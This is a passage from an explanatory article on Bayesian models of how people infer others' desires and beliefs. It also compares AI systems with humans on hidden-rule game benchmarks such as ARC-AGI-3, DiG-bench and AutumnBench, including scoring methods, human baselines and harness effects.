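Here *s* is the actual situation, *v* is what the student can see of it, b₀ and b₁ are the student's beliefs before and after looking, *d* is what the student wants, and *a* is the next action. The right-hand side is easiest to read backwards. The observer starts with a prior over situations, beliefs and desires, works out what the student can see, updates the student's beliefs to match, and uses softmax to find how likely the action would be.

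Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenes. In a second experiment, 176 people had to work out the positions of three food carts that only the student could see. They knew how the student ranked the three foods and that either of the two preferred carts might be closed. In one scene, the student looks north, goes west, and then returns north to eat. Most people worked out that the favourite cart was in the west but closed, and that the second favourite was in the north. Players can learn about a game in the same way by watching another player look through a door and turn back.

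Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two versions that each lacked one part, and with a rule that used only the direction of movement. The table shows how well each correlated with people's judgments.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The student already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
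| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out false beliefs or the effort of walking made the model worse at predicting people's judgments about both desires and beliefs, which is good evidence that people consider desires and beliefs together. However, the 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or looking behind the building and coming back. Within a type, the model's predictions about desires had no reliable relation to people's judgments, so the 0.91 correlation for desires mostly reflects how well the model predicted differences between the types.

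The movement rule matched the full model on beliefs, but it had ten adjustable weights for the first experiment, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters. For the hidden carts, it needed 48 new weights and still did much worse than the full model, which used the same principles as before. The second experiment therefore supports inverse planning more strongly than the first.

### Inferring costs as well as rewards

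Both of these studies assume that the observer knows how costly each step is. In real life, an observer may have to infer that too, since a walk that is easy for one person can be exhausting for another. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, propose that even young children expect people to choose whatever gives them the most reward after subtracting the cost. An observer can then infer both from someone's actions:

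P(C, R | actions) ∝ P(actions | C, R) × P(C, R)

Here *C* is the set of costs and *R* is the set of rewards. The rule for refusals is the reverse of the rule for choices. Someone who won't cross the room for a free meal can't want it much, but someone who won't cross the city for it might still like it a lot.

Several experiments with children fit this proposal. In one, five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally near, and cookies when the cookies were nearer. The puppet had chosen each treat once, but the children said it preferred crackers. In another, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked them equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. When the researchers asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers. Neither puppet had tried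 to climb, so the children must have reasoned that a puppet that wanted the crackers would have climbed to get them if it could.

Even two-year-olds seem to consider how hard it is for someone to help when they judge how nice that person is. In one experiment, children watched one puppet start a musical toy on the first try and another need several attempts. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children preferred to play with the more skilful puppet but judged the clumsy one to be nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for it.

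The theory could also explain why the children with the squeaking toy assumed that the adult had shown them everything. If showing another function takes almost no effort, a helpful teacher has no reason to leave it out. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues predict that learners should expect less complete lessons when teaching takes more effort. They cite a study in which children preferred a teacher who showed everything when that was easy, and one who showed just enough when showing everything took a lot of effort.

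### Effort and value in infancy

Well before they can talk, babies expect others to act efficiently. After watching a character hop over a barrier to reach a second character, they look longer if it keeps hopping once the barrier is gone than if it goes straight there. Psychologists usually take longer looking as a sign of surprise.

In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants also use effort to work out what a character wants. Eighty infants watched cartoons of a character that would jump a low barrier but not a medium one to reach one target, and a medium barrier but not a high one to reach a second target. The character then stood between the two targets with nothing in the way and went to one of them. If infants had inferred that it valued the second target more, they should have looked longer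 when it chose the first.

| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time when it chose the lower-effort target | Looking time when it chose the higher-effort target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers of different heights | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps of different steepness | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps of different widths | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

The character reached each target equally often and reacted in the same way to both, so infants couldn't have relied on how often it reached a target or how pleased it seemed. The ramps ruled out distance and speed as explanations, and the gaps ruled out a simple rule that characters climb higher for things they like. Each result is modest, and the researchers hadn't predicted the direction of the first, but together they are fairly convincing evidence that infants relate what a character will do for a target to what it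 will choose later.

It is less clear which drawbacks of an action infants consider. Before the third experiment, they saw a ball roll into each gap and shatter, so a wider gap may have looked more dangerous as well as more tiring. *Dangerous Ground* found that one-year-olds treat danger as a drawback. They looked longer when a character took a riskier route although a safer one was available, and they judged how much it valued its goal by the risk it accepted.

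### When people don't plan well

The theory that observers expect others to choose rationally can be true even though people often act against their own interests, because observers can be wrong. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compare this expectation to everyday beliefs about physics, which are oversimplified but still help people catch a ball. Baker and colleagues add that experiments on human irrationality may be so striking because people expect others to be rational. These arguments only partly answer the objection that people are often irrational. Baker and colleagues' food-truck study left out five of its original 78 scenes because the student's path didn't fit the assumption of rational action, so it can't show how people interpret someone who seems to act senselessly.

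Softmax treats mistakes as random slips, but many real mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead. Suppose a key in the courtyard works only once and fits both a chest and the door. A player opens the chest and then can't open the door. Beforehand, an observer thinks the player is equally likely to want the contents of the chest or to want to get through the door. A player who wanted the contents would open the chest, say, 90% of the time. If the observer assumes that a player who wanted to get through the door would plan almost perfectly and waste the key only 1% of the time, the probability that this was the player's goal falls to about 1%. If the observer assumes that such a player would look only one step ahead and waste the key 40% of the time, the probability is about 31%. An observer who allows for short-sighted planning can therefore recognise a failed plan that an observer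 who assumes near-perfect planning would almost certainly mistake for a different goal.

Some models for inferring what people want and believe assume a limited planner instead of an ideal one. The success of Collins and colleagues' Intuitive Gamer suggests that people do the same when they predict other players' moves. Observers also allow for behaviour that involves hardly any planning. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* cites work showing that people notice when someone is following a script or a habit. A person who buys lunch at the same truck every day may no longer be comparing it with the others, so today's visit is weak evidence of what they would choose if they thought about it.

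People don't always make enough allowance for bad planning when they infer what others want. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that when a friend fails to do a small favour, we may conclude that the friend doesn't care, when the friend meant to help but planned badly.

None of this shows whether observers apply a theory of how people plan or instead imagine what they would do themselves, since the same equations describe both. Baker and colleagues propose testing this by measuring how observers plan in a situation and checking whether that predicts how they interpret other people in it.

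### Too many possible goals

Any action is consistent with an unlimited number of goals. The person who walked to the far truck might have gone there to post a letter. If the observer had allowed a 10% chance of an errand unrelated to food, the probability that the person preferred the far truck would have been about 88% instead of more than 99.9%. The observer was nearly certain partly because the example included so few explanations.

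Bayes' rule helps keep an observer from inventing a special goal for every detour, because elaborate goals start with lower priors. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a neighbour has a regular errand at a certain corner. A neighbour with the errand would pass the corner on 90% of walks home, and one without it on 10%. After one such walk, the probability of an errand is 32%, and after three in a row it is 97%. In the third maze experiment, people likewise became more confident that an alien had a stop to make on its way when it kept passing through the same square from different starting points.

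More observations don't always reveal what someone wants or believes. If there is nothing else to eat, a 30% chance of a meal worth 10 justifies the same walk as a 60% chance of one worth 5, so the walk alone doesn't show whether the person strongly wants the meal or confidently expects to find it. The person may also just enjoy walking. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and drop the assumption when it can't explain what they see. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, people watched someone else choose between slot machines without seeing what the machines paid out. The researchers point out that their model finds a set of payouts that would explain the choices, but those may not be the true payouts. Inverse reward design, a method for AI systems, deals with a related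 uncertainty by treating a person's written goal as evidence of what they wanted.

In the laboratory, experimenters keep the problem manageable by supplying a list of possible goals. The maze participants knew that the alien wanted A, B or C, and the food-truck participants knew which trucks existed. The models had the same lists, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show how people think of possible goals in the first place. The third maze experiment went a little further, since its model allowed for a stop at any square. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use a language model to propose the hypotheses instead.

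Inferring preferences can still be feasible in richer settings when the possible preferences are known. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, people playing a game with virtual predators worked out what the predators were drawn to by watching them move. A Bayesian model of the same general kind explained their inferences. Because the players had learned what the predators preferred as well as how they tended to move, they could apply what they knew to new surroundings.

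The predators weren't trying to hide their preferences, but people sometimes do. A house buyer may pretend to be uninterested to get a better price. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* models two players in this position and finds that a player who reasons about the observer will distort the evidence its actions give. An observer who expects this can discount the evidence, as when a seller ignores the buyer's show of indifference and keeps the original price.

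## AI systems and people compared on games with hidden rules

Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover both the rules and the goal of each game. The best language models scored below 1% on it in March 2026, but one scored 100% in November. Published comparisons between people and AI systems at this kind of learning can therefore disagree completely if they date from different months. Their results also depend on which people the researchers tested and how much the model could remember under the harness they used.

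### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize set up a small studio to make the games. It published 25 of them, uses another 55 (the semi-private set) to test companies' models, and keeps 55 more for a competition. The public games are easier, and ARC Prize leaves them out of its official scores because developers can prepare for them.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win. The designers tested whether games were too alike. Two games probably were if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

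The score for a level compares the number of actions the player took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

The score for a level is the squared ratio of the baseline's action count to the player's, so a player who needs ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* explains the squaring as a penalty for inefficient play, since an unsquared ratio would still give 50% to a player who took twice as many actions as the baseline.

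The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Beating the baseline earns up to 15% extra on a level, which can make up for a slow level elsewhere. However, a player can't score more for a game than the combined weight of the levels they finished. This is how the formula works out for a game with six levels:

| How the player did | Score for the game |
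|---|---|
| Finished all six levels at the human baseline | 100% |
| Finished all six with 10% more actions | 83% |
| Finished all six with twice as many actions | 25% |
| Finished three at the baseline, then got stuck | 29% |
| Finished three with twice as many actions, then got stuck | 7% |

A score of 25% to 30% could thus come from a slow player who solves everything or from a quick one who gets stuck halfway.

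To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median on a level. It argues that this hardly affects scores, because a level that took so long would earn 4% at most. The cutoff does have little effect on the score for that level, but the model also loses its chance at the later levels, which count the most.

### What the human baseline means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which launched the benchmark, put the human score at 100% and the score of frontier AI at 0.26%. Most of the people ARC Prize tested did not finish every game, so the human score does not show that an ordinary person can.

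ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and paid them about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved. Usually ten or slightly more people tried each game, once each, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. Across these games, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80.

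Some players who failed could probably have succeeded if they had kept trying. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had about 20, and the $5 bonus gave them a reason to leave a hard game for an easier one.

The baseline for each level is a median of only the people who completed it. For the last level of bp35, that was two people out of 14. The last levels also have the most weight. A score of 100% therefore means playing about as efficiently as the people who could solve the games, which is a higher standard than matching a typical participant.

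OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure because it was defending its own model's low score, but 48% fits well with the share of attempts that people finished.

The baseline is lenient in one respect, because ARC Prize paid people to solve games, not to use fewer moves. It originally used the second-best player's move count, but found that one lucky choice early in a level could set a baseline that others could not reach. Switching to the median and allowing the 15% extra together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

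### From under 1% to 100%

The table combines the scores from the launch, ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra and ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists models up to 20 November 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models | 0.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
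| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | Not stated |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

GPT-6's listed score is 99.95%, close to Astra's result with OpenAI's harness and far from Astra's result with the standard one. The scores near 100% from October and November probably also come from harnesses that preserve more of the model's earlier work.

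Many smaller models have hardly improved on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% the same month, and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 35%, is an exception. The low-scoring models can still work out rules when they are given examples. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark that supplies worked examples of a rule and asks for the next case, Inkling 2 Small scored 82% and the DeepSeek model 78%. They seem to struggle when they have to find the evidence themselves and then act on it, although ARC-AGI-3's harsh scoring exaggerates the contrast.

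ARC Prize found that once a leading language model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. With OpenAI's harness and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used on average 52% fewer actions per level than the baseline. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even after learning to solve the games. The winning program in an early competition in 2025 did rely on trying a great many actions. It predicted which ones would change the picture and scored 12.6%.

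The jump in scores may partly come from practice on similar games. The 25 public games came out in March 2026, and Opus 5 and Astra have training data from after that date. They can't have memorised the semi-private games from the public ones, but a company could train a model on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize suspects this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether on purpose or not. While solving a task from ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta, which is the correct code for these puzzles, although the instructions hadn't mentioned it.

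The result would still be useful if the model had practised on similar games. People also rely heavily on what they already know, as Dubey and colleagues showed, and anyone who has played video games has spent years finding out what the buttons do. The model would still have to discover the particular rules of each new game. But the more similar games it has seen, the less its score shows about how it would cope with an unfamiliar kind of problem.

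### What the harness lets a model remember

A language model carries nothing from one move to the next unless the harness gives it back. ARC Prize's standard harness gave GPT-5.6 Sol its recent moves and the short notes it had written beside them, but discarded the private reasoning behind each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history holds only about 40 frames, while a single late level of one public game takes people about 50 moves.

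OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. According to OpenAI, this was because Sol no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn.

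ARC Prize's later tests of Astra on the semi-private games show how large the effect can be.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's harness, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the model's score. Even the "none" setting gained more than 60 points, although it should produce little private reasoning to preserve, so the handling of long histories probably matters a good deal too. In the standard harness, "none" oddly did twice as well as "low". Perhaps a model that can't think privately puts more of its thinking into its written replies, which the standard harness keeps.

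ARC Prize had good reasons for starting with a plain harness. Before the launch, it asked researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. A score like 97.1% may reflect the harness writer's ingenuity more than the model's. ARC Prize also wanted to compare companies' models under the same conditions.

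OpenAI replied that no benchmark measures a model on its own and that its two settings had nothing to do with ARC-AGI-3. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that harnesses built for the benchmark were not allowed but that general settings open to every customer were. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as they all reported their settings and costs. Since September, ARC Prize has published both kinds of result.

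The claim in that headline is weaker than it looks because it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games, which are harder. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

A harness that preserves the model's reasoning seems fairer for comparing AI systems with people, since the people in San Francisco could remember their thoughts between moves. But a harness can also give a model help that those people didn't have. On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored about 20% with the standard harness and 58.7% in Claude Code, which let it keep notes and run programs. It scored 99.2% with the harness from *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is built around programs that simulate the game.

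Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Games made of text

ARC-AGI-3 presents its games as pictures, or as grids of numbers representing them, so a model could fail because it can't recognize the objects. *DiG-bench*, published in August 2026, avoids this problem by using 70 games built from short strings of characters. The hidden rules can be elaborate. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, Knaves tell the truth when there are more Knights than Knaves.

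A game called P-21 shows the kind of experiment a player needs. The player already knows that using an object marked *n* builds a bridge, but the bridge is too short for the next barrier, which is three characters wide. In the game's sandbox, where experiments don't use up lives, the player learns that standing on a tilde (~) triples the effect of an action. By then the main level can no longer be won, so the player lets it run out and starts again. On the second attempt, the player carries the tilde to the barrier, stands on the tilde and builds a bridge that is long enough.

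The researchers ran eight models with a simple harness that kept their earlier reasoning where possible.

| Model | Games won, all 70 | Games won, hardest 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1% | 0% |

The 18 wins for Gemini mentioned earlier include every game it won at least once, while the table averages repeated runs. Most models played each game only once, so small differences between them mean little.

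People solved all 70 games, in the sense that at least one person finished each game at the first attempt. This way of counting is even more generous than ARC Prize's. The researchers found their players through academics and puzzle communities and encouraged them to use pen and paper. They wanted only to confirm that a person could win each game, and did not measure how often people succeed. If we count the models in the same way, by taking the best one for each game, they won 57.

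Newer models have closed much of that gap. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra with a basic harness on the 21 public games, which cover all levels of difficulty. It won 11 at medium reasoning effort, 16 at high and 19 at maximum. It won all 21 at maximum effort with the researchers' own harness. Astra's training data ends in April 2026, four months before the games came out, so it can't have learned their rules from that data. This is some of the best evidence that a current model can work out unfamiliar rules, although 21 games is a small sample and Astra may have been trained on similar games.

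DiG-bench also converted five public games from ARC-AGI-3 into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five in about as many steps as people, even though it had scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. DiG-bench presents this as evidence that much of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 lies in seeing and spatial reasoning. That may be right, but the text versions also used a harness that preserved Gemini's reasoning, and the Astra results show how much that can matter. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run the picture and text versions with the same memory.

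### Learning over repeated attempts

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether players improve at a game when they play it more than once. It uses 20 original text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch gets a player promoted and working hard doesn't. Each player attempts a game five times, or ten times if it is one of the five hardest, and gets a score after every attempt.

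Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. Agents played each game in three separate trials, each with no memory of the others. The table compares the highest score players reached with their average over all attempts.

| Player | Highest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Best three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
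| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 |

Li and colleagues compared eleven models using OpenCode, a general coding harness. Opus 5's highest score was seven points higher with Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 17 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

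Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached a higher peak than any agent. But they picked whoever had the highest score in each game, so the first row combines different people. Selecting people by their highest score also inflates that score. If 25 people were equally good and their highest scores varied only by luck, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer would still be almost 20 points above the group's average, on average. The agents' figures are averages over three trials, with no such selection. The four-point gap between 84.3 and 80.1 therefore gives no reason to think that people generally do better. Even the best five people in each game, about a fifth of those who played, peaked below Opus 5.5.

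The human players' lower average is more informative, because selecting players by highest score should, if anything, have raised it. People seem to have averaged lower because they played differently. Li and colleagues compared the best three people in each game with the agents and found that people changed their actions more from one attempt to the next. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, people set a new personal best 33% of the time and agents 22%. Trying something new lowers the average when it fails, but it sometimes leads to a better strategy. Agents more often kept to a strategy that worked fairly well. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, Opus 5 concluded after several failures that more valuable gems were impossible, and went on making the same gems as before.

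Agents did better in games where success depended on long sequences of actions or exact calculation. In one such game, successful agents wrote programs to infer the hidden rules, while some people tested less and less in later attempts, perhaps because they were tired of it.

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same. This helps distinguish a player who has learned a rule from one who has learned which option to pick. Li and colleagues compared these games with versions that never changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt in the unchanging versions and by 2.2 in the changing ones, while Opus 5's rate fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In a game about pleasing a boss, Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences again.

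### Commercial games

The games described so far were all written for research. To test AI systems on games that people play for fun, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, took 100 popular titles from Apple's App Store and Steam. They had a language model write simplified versions, then played these versions and corrected them. Then 106 people each played ten of the games, for two minutes per game.

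Seven models played the same games: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-32B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Since models are too slow to play in real time, the harness paused the game every second while the model chose its next actions. It also gave the model recent screenshots, a scratchpad and a description of the game, so the rules were only partly hidden.

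The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, measured as a geometric mean, which is very sensitive to failures. A model that scored 1% on 35 games and 25% on the other 65 would have an ordinary average of about 17%, but a geometric mean of about 8%. The actual results were roughly similar. Models made no real progress on 30% to 40% of the games and reached 10% to 30% of the human score on most of the others.

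Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, because models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. They struggled most with games that required memory, planning or learning how the game worked. All seven models predate the improvements of 2026 and are older than the ones that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, so the 8.5% isn't a sound basis for claims about current AI systems.

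### The claim that AI fails at new games

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and several colleagues argued in 2026 that AI systems still can't play games they haven't seen. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their claim that when a language model tries such a game, "the result is almost certain failure". NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their two main reasons: language models learn from text rather than records of play, and the models' successes at famous games usually depend on software written for the particular game.

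This is no longer true of language models in general. GPT-6.2 earned its score on ARC-AGI-3, and Astra its 19 wins on DiG-bench, in games with unfamiliar rules, and neither OpenAI's two settings nor DiG-bench's basic harness contains strategies for a particular game. Togelius and colleagues also say that language models cannot build up knowledge over a long period of play. The comparison of harnesses suggests that, for games of this size, software that preserves the model's own work can largely make up for this limitation.

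Their claim is easier to defend if "new games" means the kind people buy. Their proposed test requires an AI system to play and win the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store, without earlier training on any of them, in about the time a person would need. Each game could take tens of hours of real-time play in a detailed three-dimensional world. None of the results above comes close to this, and AI GameStore, which uses two-minute versions of such games, tested only older models.

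Some results suggest progress. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen, and won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. But *Pokémon FireRed* is old and well documented, and *Slay the Spire 2* is a sequel, so the training data could have contained a lot of information relevant to both.

MazeBench tests longer exploration, in a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to collect. Running in Codex, GPT-6 Astra had collected 23 gems after about 20,700 actions. The top 50 human players collected a median of 29, but they took about 65,900 actions on average, over 37 hours of play. It is hard to tell from these figures whether GPT-6 Astra or the human players learn the world faster.

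### What closed games leave out

ARC Prize points out that its games are closed and deterministic. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which makes rules much easier to learn. If the rule is that a lever always opens a door, one failure disproves it. If the lever instead works either 80% or 50% of the time, a player who initially considers both rates equally likely will need about 16 tries, on average, to favour the right one by 20 to 1. EMPA's fast learning depended on the same simplification. An agent that beats people on action efficiency in deterministic games might not do so in games where it has to decide how often to repeat an experiment.

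The games are closed because their designers fixed what counts as winning. A player has to discover the goal, but can be sure that it exists and that the game will signal when they reach it. This certainty helps in the way Van de Mosselaer and Gualeni describe, by giving the player a reason to keep looking. In a sandbox game, or in most work, nobody guarantees that a solution exists, and people have to decide for themselves what is worth achieving.

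ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out most of what a designer uses to communicate with players, such as the glowing key in the courtyard. Some objects may move as if they had a purpose, but the player never has to work out that a character has a false belief or is hiding what it wants. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence that a system can discover how a small, consistent world works, but almost no evidence about whether it can understand people.

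## What AI agents learn about a game

A player can win a level while holding a false idea of how the game works. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions, on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported the character it controlled. The first level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

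The same 37 actions also won under the true rules, so someone who sees only the win can't tell which rules the player believed. The player's answers to questions about the rest of the game can reveal more, and so can what the player wrote while playing.

### Exploring first, answering later

AutumnBench, which Warrier and colleagues built around environment-level queries, tests what players learn about a game separately from whether they can win it. It has 43 small grid worlds, including versions of board games and simulations of plant growth. Players explore a world for as long as they like, with no goal or score, and can reset it at any time. They know what kind of question will follow, but not the exact question. Each world has three questions, for a total of 129.

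Warrier and colleagues illustrate the format with a treasure hunt on a 5 by 5 grid. The player sees a gold square, a grey square that moves with the arrow keys, and a blue bar across the top. The grey square is a probe, and the bar shows the probe's squared distance from the nearest treasure, with −1, 0 or 1 added at random at every step. At least one treasure looks like empty background until the player clicks on it.

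A player who knows none of this might move the probe next to the gold square and see the bar get shorter. The bar could measure distance or be a countdown. If the player then does nothing for a few steps, the bar goes up and down slightly, so it isn't a countdown and part of the reading must be random. Later the bar gets short in a corner with no gold nearby. A player who has understood the bar will suspect something is hidden there and click.

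The three kinds of question would test this understanding in different ways:

- *Prediction.* The player watches a sequence of moves in which part of the final frame is covered, and picks one of six ways to fill the gap.
- *Change detection.* The player acts in the world while one rule changes. For example, the bar might start to show the distance to the farthest treasure. The player has to find the first frame that the old rules could not have produced. A reading that is off by one proves nothing, because the random part allows it, but a reading that is off by three does.
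- *Planning.* The player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets.

In change detection, an answer more than one step too early scores nothing, and a late answer gets partial credit. For example, answering step 40 when the change came at step 20 scores 0.71.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. Of these models, o3 scored highest, at 27.5%, compared with 90.2% for people. The researchers later tested Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9%.

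| Question | Claude Opus 4.6 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 44.2% | 17% (one option in six) |
| Change detection | 19.8% | – |
| Planning | 55.8% | 40% (random actions, up to 1,000 steps) |

The planning score is the weakest evidence of a world model, since random actions reach many of the targets. Luck helps less with change detection because players have to expect a particular result to notice that something else happened.

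The human figure is generous because the researchers used the 80th percentile of about 20 people's scores on each question to represent an engaged participant. On a question marked only right or wrong, about five successes in 20 attempts are enough to give the human figure full marks.

A low score doesn't prove that a player lacks a model of the world either. The researchers also tested a program that had the true rules of every world, and it did significantly worse than the human standard on all three kinds of question. It planned at most ten steps ahead and searched for changes by acting at random, so it often failed to use the rules well.

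Opus 4.6 is the newest model in these results, and it predates the sharp rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026.

### Why people start again

On average, people reset every world at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people also repeated much more of what they had just done than the models did. On a scale where 1 means the same sequence of actions, people's play before and after a reset scored 0.64, and the models' play scored between 0.19 and 0.36.

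Repeating a sequence of actions with one change is a good way to run an experiment. A player in the courtyard could restart, take the same path to the door and leave out only the key. If the door stays shut, the key probably made the difference. Warrier and colleagues think that people use resets in this way, but note that they have shown only an association. People may have restarted to watch something they had missed, since they saw the worlds run at three to eight frames a second, while the models had unlimited time for each step. Researchers could test the explanation by forbidding resets and seeing whether people's scores fall.

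Limited exploration doesn't seem to be the main reason for the models' low scores. While exploring, o3 triggered 78% of the rules in an average world and Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 83%, compared with 93% for people. A model tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more of the rules, but the correlations were modest (0.29 to 0.40). Another problem seems to be that the models sometimes answered according to the rules they had inferred, even after writing in their reasoning that the test frames contradicted those rules.

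### Stating the rule

A player who knows only some of a world's rules can still answer some questions about it, but *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes a test in which the player has to state the rule exactly. The test adapts the game Zendo, in which players try to work out which arrangements of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids obey a hidden rule, such as "an odd number of pieces" or "more red pieces than blue".

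The player starts with one scene that obeys a hidden rule and one that doesn't. On each turn, the player designs a new scene, predicts whether it obeys the rule and finds out the answer. The player may guess the rule only after a correct prediction. If the guess is wrong, the game shows a scene that disproves it. The player wins by stating a rule logically equivalent to the hidden one before seeing more than 30 scenes.

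The researchers ran 28 of these games, five times each, with several kinds of agent. Some were language models that could see images and played directly. Others used a language model to propose rules and then weighed them with Bayes' rule, or used one to describe the scenes and then searched for a program that fitted them. For comparison, they built a specialised program that already had a vision system trained on these scenes and a language for expressing the rules. Nineteen people played six of the games.

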